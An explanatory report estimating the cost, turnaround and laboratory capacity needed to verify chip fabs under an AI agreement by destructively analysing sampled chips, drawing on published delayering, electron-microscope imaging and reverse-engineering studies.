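# Complete destructive analysis of leading-edge chips: cost, turnaround and laboratory capacity for fab verification

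## What complete analysis of a chip involves and where the time goes

Destructive analysis of a computer chip means stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and working out the circuit from the pictures. Engineers usually call this hardware reverse engineering. Commercial laboratories use it to study competitors' products and support patent cases, according to *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* by Torrance and James, who worked for the Canadian reverse-engineering firm Chipworks. *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes how a defence buyer who does not trust an offshore factory can recover the layout of a finished chip and compare it with the original design.

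An international agreement on AI could give inspectors a similar task. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspection of chip factories (fabs) among its measures, for example to confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a laboratory step, in which inspectors review a design and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it. Under such an agreement, a fab would declare what it has produced, and an inspector may take a chip from its output and destroy it to check the claim.

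X-ray imaging can catch odd packaging and some physical irregularities, but confirming the structure of the circuit generally means taking the chip apart, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Laboratories usually do this only for small samples and suspect lots. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and concluded that no single technique protects well enough, so destructive analysis would be one check among several.

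A wafer is a thin disc of silicon. The fab prints the same circuit many times across it, then saws it into dies, each a single piece of silicon carrying one circuit. To print the pattern, the fab projects light through a mask set, which is a group of patterned plates with at least one for each patterned layer. Designers specify the shapes in a layout file, usually in GDSII format. Barring defects, every die printed from one mask set carries the same circuit, so destroying one die provides information about thousands of others. However, a finished chip has no trustworthy mark identifying the mask set used to print it.

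The transistors sit at the bottom of the die, beneath layers of metal wiring separated by insulator. Small vertical plugs called vias connect one metal layer to the next. Torrance and James were already seeing up to 12 metal layers at the 45 nm node. A node is a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips, though at recent nodes the number is a label rather than a measured length. A die with 12 metal layers has about 25 surfaces to image if the laboratory treats the vias as separate layers.

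### From package to netlist

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and divides the recovery of a chip's netlist (the list of its gates and their connections) into five stages: sample preparation, imaging, stitching and stacking, segmentation, and netlist extraction.

Laboratories lose dies during sample preparation. The operator dissolves a plastic package in acid, or mills off the metal lid if the package holds several dies. The operator then delayers the die, removing one layer at a time by liquid etching, polishing, plasma or an ion beam. The surface has to stay flat, otherwise parts of two layers show at once. The operator also has to stop before removing any of the layer below, and in manual "endpoint detection" does this by pausing to check the die under a microscope. Differences in material and thickness make delayering harder.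 A 65 nm phone chip that Torrance and James took apart had insulating films as thin as 47 nm and metal up to 1.4 micrometres thick, and they estimated that a modern laboratory needed over a hundred removal recipes.

*Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, by Botero, Wilson and colleagues, puts preparation and delayering at about half a day. It cites a 130 nm chip whose four layers took 232, 199, 26 and 42 minutes, a little over eight hours in all. That die measured only 0.56 mm², though. Wide, thin layers are hard to keep flat, and a single scratch from laboratory dust sometimes ruins a sample, according to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* by Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019). Botero and colleagues also report problems with polishing and surface damage below 10 nm, so half a day seems a poor estimate for a large modern die.

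Imaging is where the machine hours go. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) builds its picture pixel by pixel, resting an electron beam on each spot for a set "dwell time". For one layer, roughly:

scan time = (layer area ÷ pixel area) × dwell time + time spent moving between tiles

The time to image one layer of a chip depends on pixel size and on how long the beam dwells on each pixel. Botero and colleagues reproduce timings for a 130 nm chip of 1.5 × 1.5 mm. With pixels about 39 nm wide and a dwell of 1 microsecond, one layer takes 1 hour 33 minutes. With pixels about 10 nm wide and a dwell of 100 microseconds, the same layer takes 30 days and 20 hours. Beam dwell accounts for 27 of those days (5,625 tiles × 4.2 million pixels × 100 microseconds).

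A longer dwell time on each pixel gives cleaner images, but a better machine can avoid most of the wait. Botero and colleagues also mention a microscope built for chip scanning that covered 1 mm² in 4.9 hours with 10 nm pixels, and a faster scan generator cut that to 0.7 hours. Finer circuits need smaller pixels, which increase the scan time. Going from 10 nm to 2 nm pixels means 25 times as many per square millimetre, so at the same speed per pixel, the 4.9-hour scan would take about five days for one square millimetre of a single layer.

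Imaging can also introduce errors. Insulating material charges under the beam, which leaves bright and dark patches in the image, and long exposure deposits a film of contamination on the surface. With a single die, delayering and imaging alternate, so a bad image cannot be retaken after the next round of stripping.

Each image covers only a small tile of the layer, so the next step is to stitch the tiles together. For a 10 × 10 mm die at roughly 10 nm resolution, *Capturing Die Layout of Obsolete ASIC Using Extreme Field of View SEM* gives about 10,000 images and nearly 100 gigabytes per layer of wiring. (At one byte per pixel, a full scan with 10 nm pixels would be a terabyte, so the team presumably used coarser pixels or compressed the files.) Software aligns neighbouring tiles by matching their overlap, which works badly where tiles look alike, as they often do on modern metal layers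 full of near-identical parallel lines. Botero and colleagues describe one fix that uses blemishes left by delayering as landmarks. The software then stacks the finished layers, using the vias to align them.

Segmentation means deciding which pixels are wire, via, transistor or insulator. Researchers mostly use neural networks for this, trained on examples that people have to label by hand. A network trained on one chip often does poorly on another because the shapes, materials and microscope settings differ. Karadağ and colleagues call full automation unrealistic and manual correction unavoidable, but they cite papers from 2018 to 2022, which are weak evidence about what current image models could do. Even better software can't recover a wire that is hidden by a grain of dust in the image.

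Netlist extraction follows the wires through the vias from gate to gate. A speck that bridges two lines becomes a short circuit in the netlist, and a missed via becomes a break. Automatic rules can flag some of these errors, such as a via with no wire attached or two outputs tied together. To reduce errors, Torrance and James's team annotated everything twice and compared the two versions, but their chip had just 12,000 logic gates, whereas the largest modern chips have billions of transistors. Even a perfect netlist is only a flat list of parts, so finding out what the circuit does takes further work, much of it by expert analysts.

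### How deep an inspector needs to go

Some questions can be answered without all five stages. The shallowest option is a package teardown, in which analysts open the package and count, measure and photograph what is inside. Torrance and James used optical and X-ray images to show that each 64-gigabit memory part in an iPod was really two stacked packages with four dies apiece. An inspector could use the same method to check whether a processor package contains the declared number and size of dies. A teardown won't reveal what circuit those dies carry.

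For a cross-section, the laboratory cuts through a die and examines the cut edge. According to Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, this reveals the node, the materials and the layer dimensions, and an analyst with a database of known processes may be able to identify the specific technology. That would help check a fab's claim that it runs only an older process. But quite different chips made on the same process can look much the same in cross-section.

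In layout comparison, the laboratory images the die and checks the images against the declared layout file, so it doesn't have to work out the circuit from scratch. Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, imaging the bottom layer from the back of the die and comparing each logic cell with its entry in the file. Dust and debris caused some of their false alarms. Checking one layer is much cheaper than checking 25, but it could miss a change confined to the wiring above.

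Full-chip extraction images every layer of the whole die and recovers the complete netlist without needing a reference layout. An inspector would want it when the fab has not supplied a layout file, or when a comparison has found differences that nobody can explain.

Layout comparison seems well suited to routine checks of declared production, since the fab can be required to hand over the layout file. A match proves that the die agrees with the file, but not that the file describes a permitted chip, so someone also has to review each design once.

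### Why one result can use up several dies

Laboratories often sacrifice one die to a cross-section before they start removing layers, because the layer thicknesses determine the removal method. Torrance and James then call for a separate sample for each metal layer and another for the transistors. Botero and colleagues likewise repeat a recommendation they credit to Chipworks, to use at least one die per layer.

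Some methods also destroy structures that another step needs. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the silicon from the back with a gas that etches away the transistors but stops at the insulation between them. An analyst who needs to see the transistors has to image them beforehand or use another die.

Accidents also add time. Karadağ and colleagues write that perfect results require several samples, partly because preparation errors are irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator exposes each surface cleanly 98% of the time. The chance of getting one die through 25 surfaces without a mishap is then 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. At 95% per surface, it falls to 28%. After a mishap, the earlier images are still good, but someone has to strip a fresh die down to the lost layer.

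A firm studying a competitor's phone chip can safely combine layers from several dies because it can assume that all the copies are alike. The inspector can't assume that, since the inspection is partly meant to catch a fab that mixes altered dies with unaltered ones. If the altered die supplies only unchanged layers, the combined picture won't show the alteration. Taking all the dies from one wafer would help, because a fab normally prints a whole wafer from one mask set.

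### Turnaround and throughput

Turnaround is the time from a sample's arrival at the laboratory to its result, and throughput is the number of complete analyses the laboratory finishes in a year. Both depend on the analysis line, which is a set of delayering, imaging and computing equipment, with its staff, that can process one die at a time.

A line that needs 30 days per die finishes about 12 dies a year. Four such lines finish about 48, but each die still takes 30 days, because the other lines can't image a layer that is still buried inside it. Extra lines do shorten the wait when dies queue. If 12 dies arrive on the same day, one line finishes the last of them after 360 days, four lines after 90 and twelve lines after 30, and a thirteenth line wouldn't reduce this further.

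A faster microscope, coarser pixels or fewer surfaces could bring the analysis below 30 days. Some of the computing can also overlap with the laboratory work, since segmentation of one layer can begin while the operator strips the next. The remaining option is to use a separate die for each surface, so that several lines can image different layers at once. The turnaround then approaches the time needed to strip one die to its deepest layer and scan it. For this, an inspector would need to collect perhaps 25 dies instead of one, and be confident that they are all the same.

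## Four chips from 90 to 28 nanometres checked against their design files

Few laboratories publish how many hours they spent analysing a chip, but Puschner and colleagues give microscope and computing hours for four chips in a 2022 preprint that appeared at a security conference in 2023. They also released the images, the software and a simplified version of the design files, because they had found almost no public case that described a check of a chip against its design files from start to finish.

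### The test

One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the four chips during doctoral work, and outside fabs had made them at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, so the group had both the chips and the true layout files. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Changing either the file or the chip creates a mismatch between the two for the comparison to detect.

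The alterations were to standard cells, small ready-made blocks (such as a single logic gate) that design software places in long rows. Filler cells, which contain no logic, take up the gaps. A "red team" changed ten randomly chosen cells in each chip's design file. In four places, the altered file had a filler cell where the real chip had a working one, which imitates a fab adding logic. In the other six, it had the wrong kind of working cell, which imitates a fab replacing one cell with another. Across the four chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells were altered, or about 0.001%. The "blue team" had to find them.

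The blue team worked from the back of the die. They milled away most of the silicon, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed bottom layer.

Next, the software had to match each part of the image to a cell in the design file. The stitched images were slightly trapezoidal, so the team had to correct the perspective as well as shift and rotate them. The software then cut out an image of every cell. Where the file had a filler cell, it searched for vias, which show up as bright round spots and shouldn't be there. For working cells, it used one example of each type as a reference and compared all the other cells with the same label against it.

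Some of this work was manual. According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software the Bochum group released, the operator measures the remaining misalignment on every fifth tile and adjusts the detection thresholds by hand. The instructions advise against fine-tuning for more than a day.

### Results and hours

The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations. The figures below come from Puschner and colleagues' slides, except for the hours per square millimetre, which are calculated from them.

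| Node | Area (mm²) | Cells | Imaging (hours) | Imaging hours per mm² | Computing (hours) | Alterations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.089 | 453,850 | 34 | 16 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.848 | 571,060 | 23 | 12 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.052 | 917,819 | 53 | 50 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.962 | 1,467,851 | 36 | 37 | 4 | 7 of 10 | 360 |

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team found every added cell on all four chips, with only 21 false alarms in that part of the check.

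The hours per square millimetre don't rise steadily as the node shrinks. The 40 nm chip took longer than the 28 nm chip, and the 65 nm chip was the quickest of the four. The operators' choice of settings presumably explains much of this. Karadağ and colleagues note that the best settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip.

Dividing imaging hours by the number of cells gives about 75 hours per million cells for the 90 nm chip, 58 for the 40 nm chip and 25 for the 28 nm chip. This crude measure suggests that the 28 nm result was worse partly because the team spent less microscope time on each cell.

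### Scaling up to a large die

The largest AI processors use dies of around 800 mm², more than 800 times the area of the 28 nm test. If the imaging time grows in proportion:

36 hours ÷ 0.962 mm² × 800 mm² ≈ 30,000 hours

A microscope running continuously would need 3.4 years to image one layer of one die. If the 28 nm chip had been imaged for as long per cell as the 40 nm chip, the estimate would be about eight years.

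Linear scaling assumes that the pixel size, dwell time and overhead per tile stay the same, that the microscope never breaks down and that no tile needs a second attempt. The operator would also have to thin 800 mm² of silicon as evenly as 1 mm² and keep the surface clean for years. The published hours cover only imaging and detection, so preparation would take additional time.

A leading-edge die also has smaller features than a 28 nm chip. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels, so the 3.4 years would become nearly 14 at the same dwell time per pixel.

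However, this university group used a microscope not designed for scanning chips, and dedicated chip-scanning machines are much faster. Botero and colleagues give a rate of 0.7 hours per square millimetre for 10 nm pixels. At that rate, 800 mm² would take 560 hours, or just over three weeks.

The Bochum images seem to be finer than that, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The four image sets take up 300 GiB, according to emsec. Assuming one byte per pixel, and allowing for the 10% overlap between tiles recorded in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the pixels average about 5 nm wide. At that pixel size and the same speed per pixel, the faster machine would need about 13 weeks for one layer, which is still a long time but far less than 3.4 years. Multi-beam SEMs, which scan many tiles' worth of surface at once, could cut it further.

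Computing time matters less, since a laboratory can divide the images among many computers. The 28 nm chip took four hours. At the same rate, an 800 mm² chip would take about 3,300 hours, which a hundred machines could finish in a day and a half. Aligning every fifth tile by hand is a bigger obstacle, and a laboratory would have to automate it.

### How the settings drive the hours

*Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues at the University of Florida, gives timings that separate the effects of pixel count and dwell time. Their sample was a smart-card chip, which they also thinned from the back and imaged at one layer. They had no layout file, so they compared quick scans with a slow, high-quality scan. They estimated that this work takes hours and a single sample, while full reverse engineering takes months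 and 50 to 100 samples.

Asadi, a member of the group, gives a fuller set of timings in lecture slides (*Trojan Scanner*), including the two for a 130 nm chip that Botero and colleagues reproduce. The timings selected below are for tiles 20 micrometres wide.

| Pixel width | Pixels per tile | 1 µs dwell | 3.2 µs dwell | 100 µs dwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nm | 512 × 512 | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 50 hours |
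| 20 nm | 1,024 × 1,024 | 3.1 hours | 6.2 hours | 196 hours |
| 10 nm | 2,048 × 2,048 | 9.4 hours | 21.7 hours | 741 hours |

Reducing the pixel size from 20 nm to 10 nm makes the scan take three to four times as long. Raising the dwell time per pixel from 3.2 to 100 microseconds, a factor of about 31, makes it take 32 to 34 times as long. The two effects multiply, and the slowest scan in the table takes almost 500 times as long as the quickest.

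Most of these times seem to have been calculated by multiplying the number of tiles by a time per tile. The chip needs 5,625 tiles of this size, and 5,625 seconds is 1.6 hours, so the quickest entries correspond to one second per tile. Rounding the time per tile to the nearest second would explain why two of them are identical. The calculation also seems to leave out the time to move the chip and refocus between tiles, in which case the real scans would take longer.

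Applied to an 800 mm² layer with 10 nm pixels, the Florida timings give about 3,300 hours (four and a half months) at 1 microsecond and 263,000 hours (30 years) at 100 microseconds. The Bochum estimate of 30,000 hours falls within this range and is not a physical limit.

Faster microscope settings produce worse images. The Florida microscope could capture the whole chip in a single six-second picture, but each pixel would be over 700 nm wide, far too coarse to show a logic gate. Short dwell times add noise, which produced small false differences when Vashistha and colleagues compared their quicker scans with the high-quality one. They could filter out many of these, but a filter that removes small spots can also remove small real changes.

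*EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated chip inspection, describes a compromise in which the microscope scans the whole area coarsely, then rescans selected parts at higher resolution. This works if the coarse scan is good enough to show where to look. It might suit a search for added logic, since the Bochum team found added cells easily even at 28 nm. But a replaced cell could look normal in the coarse scan, so there would be no reason to rescan it.

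How much detail an inspector needs depends on what they suspect. The Bochum team was looking for ten cells among as many as 1.5 million, but an inspector may only want to know whether a die is the declared product or a different chip. To check this, the inspector could image a random sample of the surface. For example, 800 squares, each 0.1 mm wide, would cover 1% of an 800 mm² die and take about 300 hours, or 12 days, to image at the 28 nm rate. If an undeclared block fills 1% of the die, the chance that every square misses it is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. However, the sample has only a 1% chance of including a single altered cell.

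### False alarms

The blue team's software raised 517 false alarms across the four chips. Lead author Endres Puschner called this a very good rate, according to Ruhr University Bochum, and it is very good for a chip of 1 mm². Co-author Steffen Becker said in an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED that a person could quickly sort out the few dozen false alarms on the larger chips.

The 28 nm chip had 360 false alarms, or one for every 4,000 cells. At the same rate, an 800 mm² die would produce around 300,000. If an analyst needs ten seconds to dismiss each one, that is 830 hours of work, or about 21 working weeks. The 65 nm rate would give only 2,600 false alarms, which the analyst could clear in a day. Saving an hour on the microscope may therefore add more than an hour of expert work later if the poorer images cause enough false alarms.

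Dust caused 161 of the 517 false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. At the average rate for the four chips, dust would obscure more than 20,000 cells on an 800 mm² die. To check those cells, the laboratory would have to clean the surface and scan it again, or prepare a second die and image the same spots, which are unlikely to be dusty on both dies.

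Becker recommends a clean room and a microscope designed for chips, though he told COMPAMED that a better microscope costs millions of dollars. He also thought the method was too laborious to be worthwhile without a concrete suspicion. He was referring to a search for tiny changes, and a sampled check of whether the die is the declared product would be much cheaper.

Better software can reduce false alarms without more imaging. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures with a new method based on the positions of vias. On the 28 nm chip, it found all six replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. Pictures of the altered cells were public by then, so this wasn't a blind test. On the 65 nm chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more than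 5,000 because the software identified bright blemishes as vias. A laboratory would probably want both methods and a way to tell early which one suits the images.

The new method needed more computing. Just locating the vias on the 28 nm chip took 20 hours on a laptop. Dorschel and colleagues also allow two to four hours of manual review per chip. Most of that time seems to go on checking the reference pattern for each type of cell, so it shouldn't grow with the size of the die. A laboratory can reuse these patterns for other chips built from the same set of cells.

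They also found that some cells with different functions look alike in these images, so more imaging does not always buy more certainty.

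## A 10-nanometre chip stripped by ion beam and imaged with many electron beams

The Bochum group exposed a single layer of each chip. But a US team from the equipment maker Varioscale and the defence contractor L3Harris worked in from the back of a 10 nm chip and imaged the lowest layers of wiring. DiBattista and colleagues published the method in February 2025. Much of it came from RAVEN, a programme on the full analysis of 10 nm chips, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded.

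### Where polishing stopped working

At 45 nm, a laboratory could still do most of the delayering by polishing the chip from the top. Patel and colleagues, from the contractor Battelle and the US Air Force, did this in 2021 on a module of about 500 × 100 micrometres (0.05 mm²). The module had 24 layers to image, eleven of them metal.

They ground the thick top metal flat with a diamond film, then polished down through the next six metal layers with a fine silica slurry. Silica wears away the insulation faster than the copper, which let them expose the copper in a controlled way. The copper smeared on the four lowest metal layers, so they had to switch to a different slurry. For most of the via layers, they dissolved the copper and photographed the empty holes.

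This didn't work at the bottom of the chip. The lowest via layer was so thin that the holes were barely visible, and tungsten underneath spoiled the image. The transistor layers were only 65 and 80 nm thick, so polishing could easily have gone through them. For these layers the team mounted other samples upside down and removed material from the back. They finished with a narrow beam of xenon ions, which removed about 50 nm at a time, and checked the surface under the microscope after each step.

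Each 50 nm step took 10 to 15 minutes on an area of 0.05 mm². An 800 mm² die is 16,000 times larger, so at the same rate one step would take between 110 and 170 days. A stronger beam would be faster, but Douglass and Godin (2023), in *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance*, also consider a narrow ion beam impractical for a whole chip. (They work for Denton Vacuum, which sells an alternative.)

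### Stripping the 10 nm chip from the back

The thinnest layers of a chip lie next to the transistors. An operator who starts at the top reaches them last, after any unevenness from the layers above has built up. DiBattista and colleagues start from the other side, so they reach these layers first. They also found that the layers are very uniform at 10 nm, which makes milling easier and quicker.

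The team first grinds the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres thick. A slight tilt during grinding could cut into the circuit on one side of a wide die. The team then inspects the die with an SEM. Differently doped regions of silicon appear brighter or darker, which helps to tell the two types of transistor apart and to identify the power and ground lines deeper in the chip.

Xenon difluoride gas then removes the remaining silicon, and the transistors with it. This should be quick, because the theoretical etch rate is around 40 micrometres a minute. Patel and colleagues used the same gas without losing the transistors, because their chip had a buried oxide layer that stopped the gas before it reached them.

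The team then strips the wiring with a beam of argon ions, about 200 micrometres wide, that scans across the die and knocks atoms off the surface. Copper and insulator normally wear away at different speeds, which leaves the surface rough. The team therefore adds water vapour, which sticks to the surface and slows the removal of each material until the rates match. They release the vapour through a wide outlet, which spreads it more evenly than an ordinary gas nozzle.

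The operator can tell when to stop milling from the ultraviolet light that material gives off as it leaves the surface. Two detectors track this light, at a wavelength of about 250 nm for silicon oxide and 325 nm for copper and tungsten. When the oxide signal fades and the metal signal rises, the beam has reached the next layer. This should save time compared with the 45 nm workflow, where the operator kept stopping to look. The lowest metal layer was also an easy place to stop because it was a dense pattern of tungsten, a heavy element that the argon beam removes slowly under water vapour.

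### What the published images show

The team published images of the three lowest metal layers and the vias between the first two. The overview of the lowest layer covers about 64 × 50 micrometres, or 1/250,000 of an 800 mm² die. Most of the close-ups show a block of memory, where the same small cell repeats, making damage easy to spot. Individual vias are visible, although the features were near the limit of the microscope's resolution.

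One image shows both the vias and the copper lines of the second metal layer. If this works for every metal layer, a laboratory wouldn't need to scan each via layer separately, and a die with 12 metal layers would have about 13 surfaces to image instead of 25.

DiBattista and colleagues say their delayering is even to within nanometres across the full chip and can be repeated through the rest of the wiring. They didn't publish a full netlist, the total hours, a price or the number of dies they ruined. The images are good evidence that the individual steps work at 10 nm, but they reveal little about how likely one particular die is to get through all of them.

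The milling was uneven in places. Decoupling capacitors in the logic area, which store electric charge, wore away more slowly than their surroundings, leaving remnants of the previous layer on top of them. The team attributes this to a build-up of positive charge from the ion beam and expects a flood of electrons to neutralise it, but the article has no images showing that this works.

The lines in the third metal layer were intact, but their brightness varied so much that conventional extraction software would struggle to trace them, if it could at all. Machine-learning methods looked much more promising in RAVEN's first attempts. More recently, *SAMSEM* (2026) adapted SAM2, a general model for finding objects in pictures, to trace metal lines. The training and test images came from 14 chips, and the method handles a range of magnifications and line widths. Uneven brightness therefore seems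 an easier problem than leftover metal, since a laboratory can run better software on old images, whereas leftover metal physically covers what the analyst wants to see.

### How a multi-beam microscope saves time

Short dwell times make an image noisy because fewer electrons hit each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of electrons, so cutting the dwell time to a quarter halves the ratio. The operator could compensate by raising the beam current, but electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam is blurrier. The detector also needs time to recover between pixels.

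A multi-beam SEM avoids these limits by spreading the current over dozens of beams, each with its own detector. The beams are arranged in a hexagon and scan the sample together, each covering its own small patch, so the microscope images the whole hexagon in the time one beam needs for one patch.

The German manufacturer of the microscope used on the 10 nm chip publishes speeds for several models. According to ZEISS's *Speed revolution*, the 91-beam MultiSEM 506 needs about six hours for one square centimetre with 3.5 nm pixels and produces up to 1.5 terabytes an hour. The arithmetic is easy to check:

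(10,000,000 nm ÷ 3.5 nm)² ≈ 8.2 trillion pixels

8.2 trillion pixels ÷ 6 hours ≈ 1.4 trillion pixels per hour

At one byte per pixel, that is 1.4 terabytes an hour, and a little overlap between tiles would explain the rest. The two figures agree, though both come from the manufacturer. *ZEISS Increases the Speed of the World's Fastest Scanning Electron Microscope* (Manton-O'Byrne, 2015) reported more than 2 trillion pixels an hour when the machine came out. That rate would cut the six hours to about four, so six hours is the more cautious figure.

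It is also about 95 times the pixel rate of the fast single-beam chip scanner that Botero and colleagues mention. With 91 beams, each beam runs at roughly the speed of a good single-beam machine, so nearly all of the gain comes from the number of beams.

The newer MultiSEM 706 also has 91 beams, but ZEISS says it takes about three hours to image a square centimetre and produces more than three terabytes of data an hour. At its shortest dwell time, 12.5 nanoseconds per pixel, the beams would cover a square centimetre in 19 minutes if they all scanned without a break. The three-hour figure presumably allows for longer dwell times and for moving the sample. On an early 61-beam version, moving, refocusing and similar delays cut the data rate roughly in half.

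ZEISS also shows a delayered chip supplied by the reverse-engineering firm TechInsights. The 706 took 1.5 seconds to image a hexagon measuring 132 × 114 micrometres. Covering a square centimetre would take about 8,900 of these hexagons, or 3.7 hours without counting the time to move between them, so three hours may be slightly optimistic for a real chip.

Even faster machines are possible. Nickell and Zeidler's *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (2019) describes one that captured 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds while imaging part of a delayered graphics processor with 5 nm pixels. Building it required replacing only a few parts of the existing design. But ZEISS's current product has 91 beams, so a laboratory may not be able to buy the larger version.

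The table scales these speeds up to one layer of an 800 mm² die.

| Microscope | Beams | Pixel width | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast single-beam chip scanner | 1 | 10 nm | 560 hours |
| The same, at equal speed per pixel | 1 | 3.5 nm | 4,600 hours |
| MultiSEM 506 | 91 | 3.5 nm | 48 hours |
| MultiSEM 706 | 91 | 3.5 nm | 24 hours |
| 331-beam version, excluding sample movement | 331 | 5 nm | 3 hours |

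The 706 cuts the scanning time for a single layer from months to about a day, so 25 surfaces would take about 25 days. Smaller pixels would cancel much of this gain. One layer would take about 12 days with 1 nm pixels at the same speed per pixel. The image might not be much sharper, because the early multi-beam machines focused their beams to suit pixels of 4 to 10 nm.

### Keeping up with the images

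One layer of an 800 mm² die imaged with 3.5 nm pixels produces about 65 terabytes of data. In *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues describe software built under RAVEN to handle data on this scale. They count about a million single-beam images per layer for a 1 cm² die with 4 nm pixels, so an 800 mm² AI die would produce around eight million.

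Imaging is faster when neighbouring images barely overlap, but a thin overlap gives the software less to match. Zhang and colleagues rely on all the beams moving together, so every pair of adjoining images between two neighbouring hexagons should have shifted by the same amount. The software finds the shift shared by most pairs and corrects the others. If there is no majority, it flags the images for another scan.

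The computers process images as they arrive, so the operator can rescan a bad area before milling the next layer. The paper on this 2019 system gives no error rate for a whole die. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) reported success with reverse-engineering software on multi-beam images, but only in preliminary tests.

### Keeping a large die flat

If a layer takes only a day to scan, delayering could become the slower step. The argon beam used on the 10 nm chip is 200 micrometres wide, so each layer of an 800 mm² die has about 20,000 beam-sized patches to mill. Milling time should grow with the area of the die, unless the laboratory uses a stronger or wider beam.

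Douglass and Godin describe the wide-beam option, in which an ion beam 5 to 20 cm across etches the whole chip at once. A mass spectrometer measures the material coming off, and the copper signal rises and falls as the beam passes through each metal layer. On a chip with seven copper layers, the operator can set the machine to stop at the third rise, which marks the fifth layer from the bottom. However, the chips they consider are typically only 5 × 5 mm.

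Fischione Instruments, a competitor, warns in its 2022 sales brochure *Model 1064 ChipMill* that a broad beam is strongest in the middle and digs a shallow bowl rather than leaving a flat surface. Fischione's machine steers a smaller beam and adjusts it continuously using measurements of the surface. It can mill up to 10 × 10 mm, and three spots spread across 8 mm differed in depth by no more than 50 nm.

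That is very flat, but probably not flat enough for a large AI die. Such a die is about 28 mm on each side, and its lowest metal layers are only tens of nanometres thick. A 50 nm difference in depth could expose one layer on one side of the die and the next layer on the other.

The edges of a die are a particular problem because ordinary polishing rounds off the corners and leaves a slope, as described in *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology with Early Defined Lap Stop* (2025), from the chipmaker NXP. NXP's engineers combine polishing with a plasma ion beam to protect an area of interest near the edge. They are looking for a fault in a known place, whereas an inspector who wants the full circuit needs every edge and corner to be flat.

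Equipment makers have started to target larger samples. In October 2025 the German company scia Systems announced ion-beam delayering for whole wafers up to 300 mm across and for large devices such as AI processors, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *scia Systems Expands Ion Beam Etching Capabilities to Advance Whole-Wafer Failure Analysis* (2025). The company said customers had been asking for this, but it gave no milling times or flatness measurements for a large die.

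Whole-wafer delayering could be very useful to an inspector because one run would expose the same layer on dozens of dies. If dust ruined part of one die, the laboratory could image the same part of a neighbouring die. It would still have to cut up the wafer for imaging, since the sample holder of the MultiSEM 706 takes only 10 × 10 cm.

Lasers might help when an inspector wants to see only one buried layer. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues cut close to the target layer with very short laser pulses, then cleaned the surface with an ion beam. They describe the laser as orders of magnitude faster than an ion beam alone. So far they have shown this on small areas, including a staircase cut into a test chip. The laser also destroys the layers above the target before they have been imaged.

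## Commercial circuit extraction and the laboratories that can do it

A few companies take modern chips apart commercially. The best known is TechInsights, near Ottawa, Canada, which sells its findings to chipmakers, patent lawyers and investors. It offers circuit extraction down to 3 nm, according to its *Reverse Engineering Subscriptions*. Its *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* estimates that a basic teardown may take weeks and that recovering a complete circuit can take up to several months. The company doesn't specify a die size, node or number of staff for the longer estimate.

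Most of TechInsights' work is much shallower than full extraction. Dick James, a fellow emeritus of the company, puts its yearly output at more than 2,000 chips analysed and 750 consumer products torn down. A TechInsights-sponsored article from the business publisher Raconteur says the company has more than 200 specialist reverse engineers. That is about ten chips per engineer per year, or five weeks of one person's time per chip. The two figures may come from different years, but they suggest that few jobs occupy a whole team for months.

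### Why the finest wires need 1-nanometre pixels

James gives a rule of thumb for pixel size in an account of TechInsights' methods. Each feature should be at least 5 to 10 pixels wide if software is to pick it out reliably. In the lower metal layers of the Exynos 990, a Samsung phone processor, the wires repeat every 36 nm and the gaps between them are only 6 nm wide:

6 nm ÷ 5 pixels = 1.2 nm per pixel

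6 nm ÷ 10 pixels = 0.6 nm per pixel

James therefore treats 1 nm as the largest usable pixel for these layers. With the 3.5 nm pixels that ZEISS uses to quote its multi-beam speeds, the gap between wires would be less than two pixels wide, and software could easily read two separate wires as one. Imaging at 1 nm takes 12 times as many pixels, so one layer of an 800 mm² die would produce about 800 terabytes of images.

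Wires are wider higher up in the chip, so only the lowest few metal layers need such small pixels. An inspector who has the layout file might also be able to use larger pixels, because the software only has to check whether each wire is where the layout shows it. This is a guess, since the Bochum tests didn't include the wiring layers.

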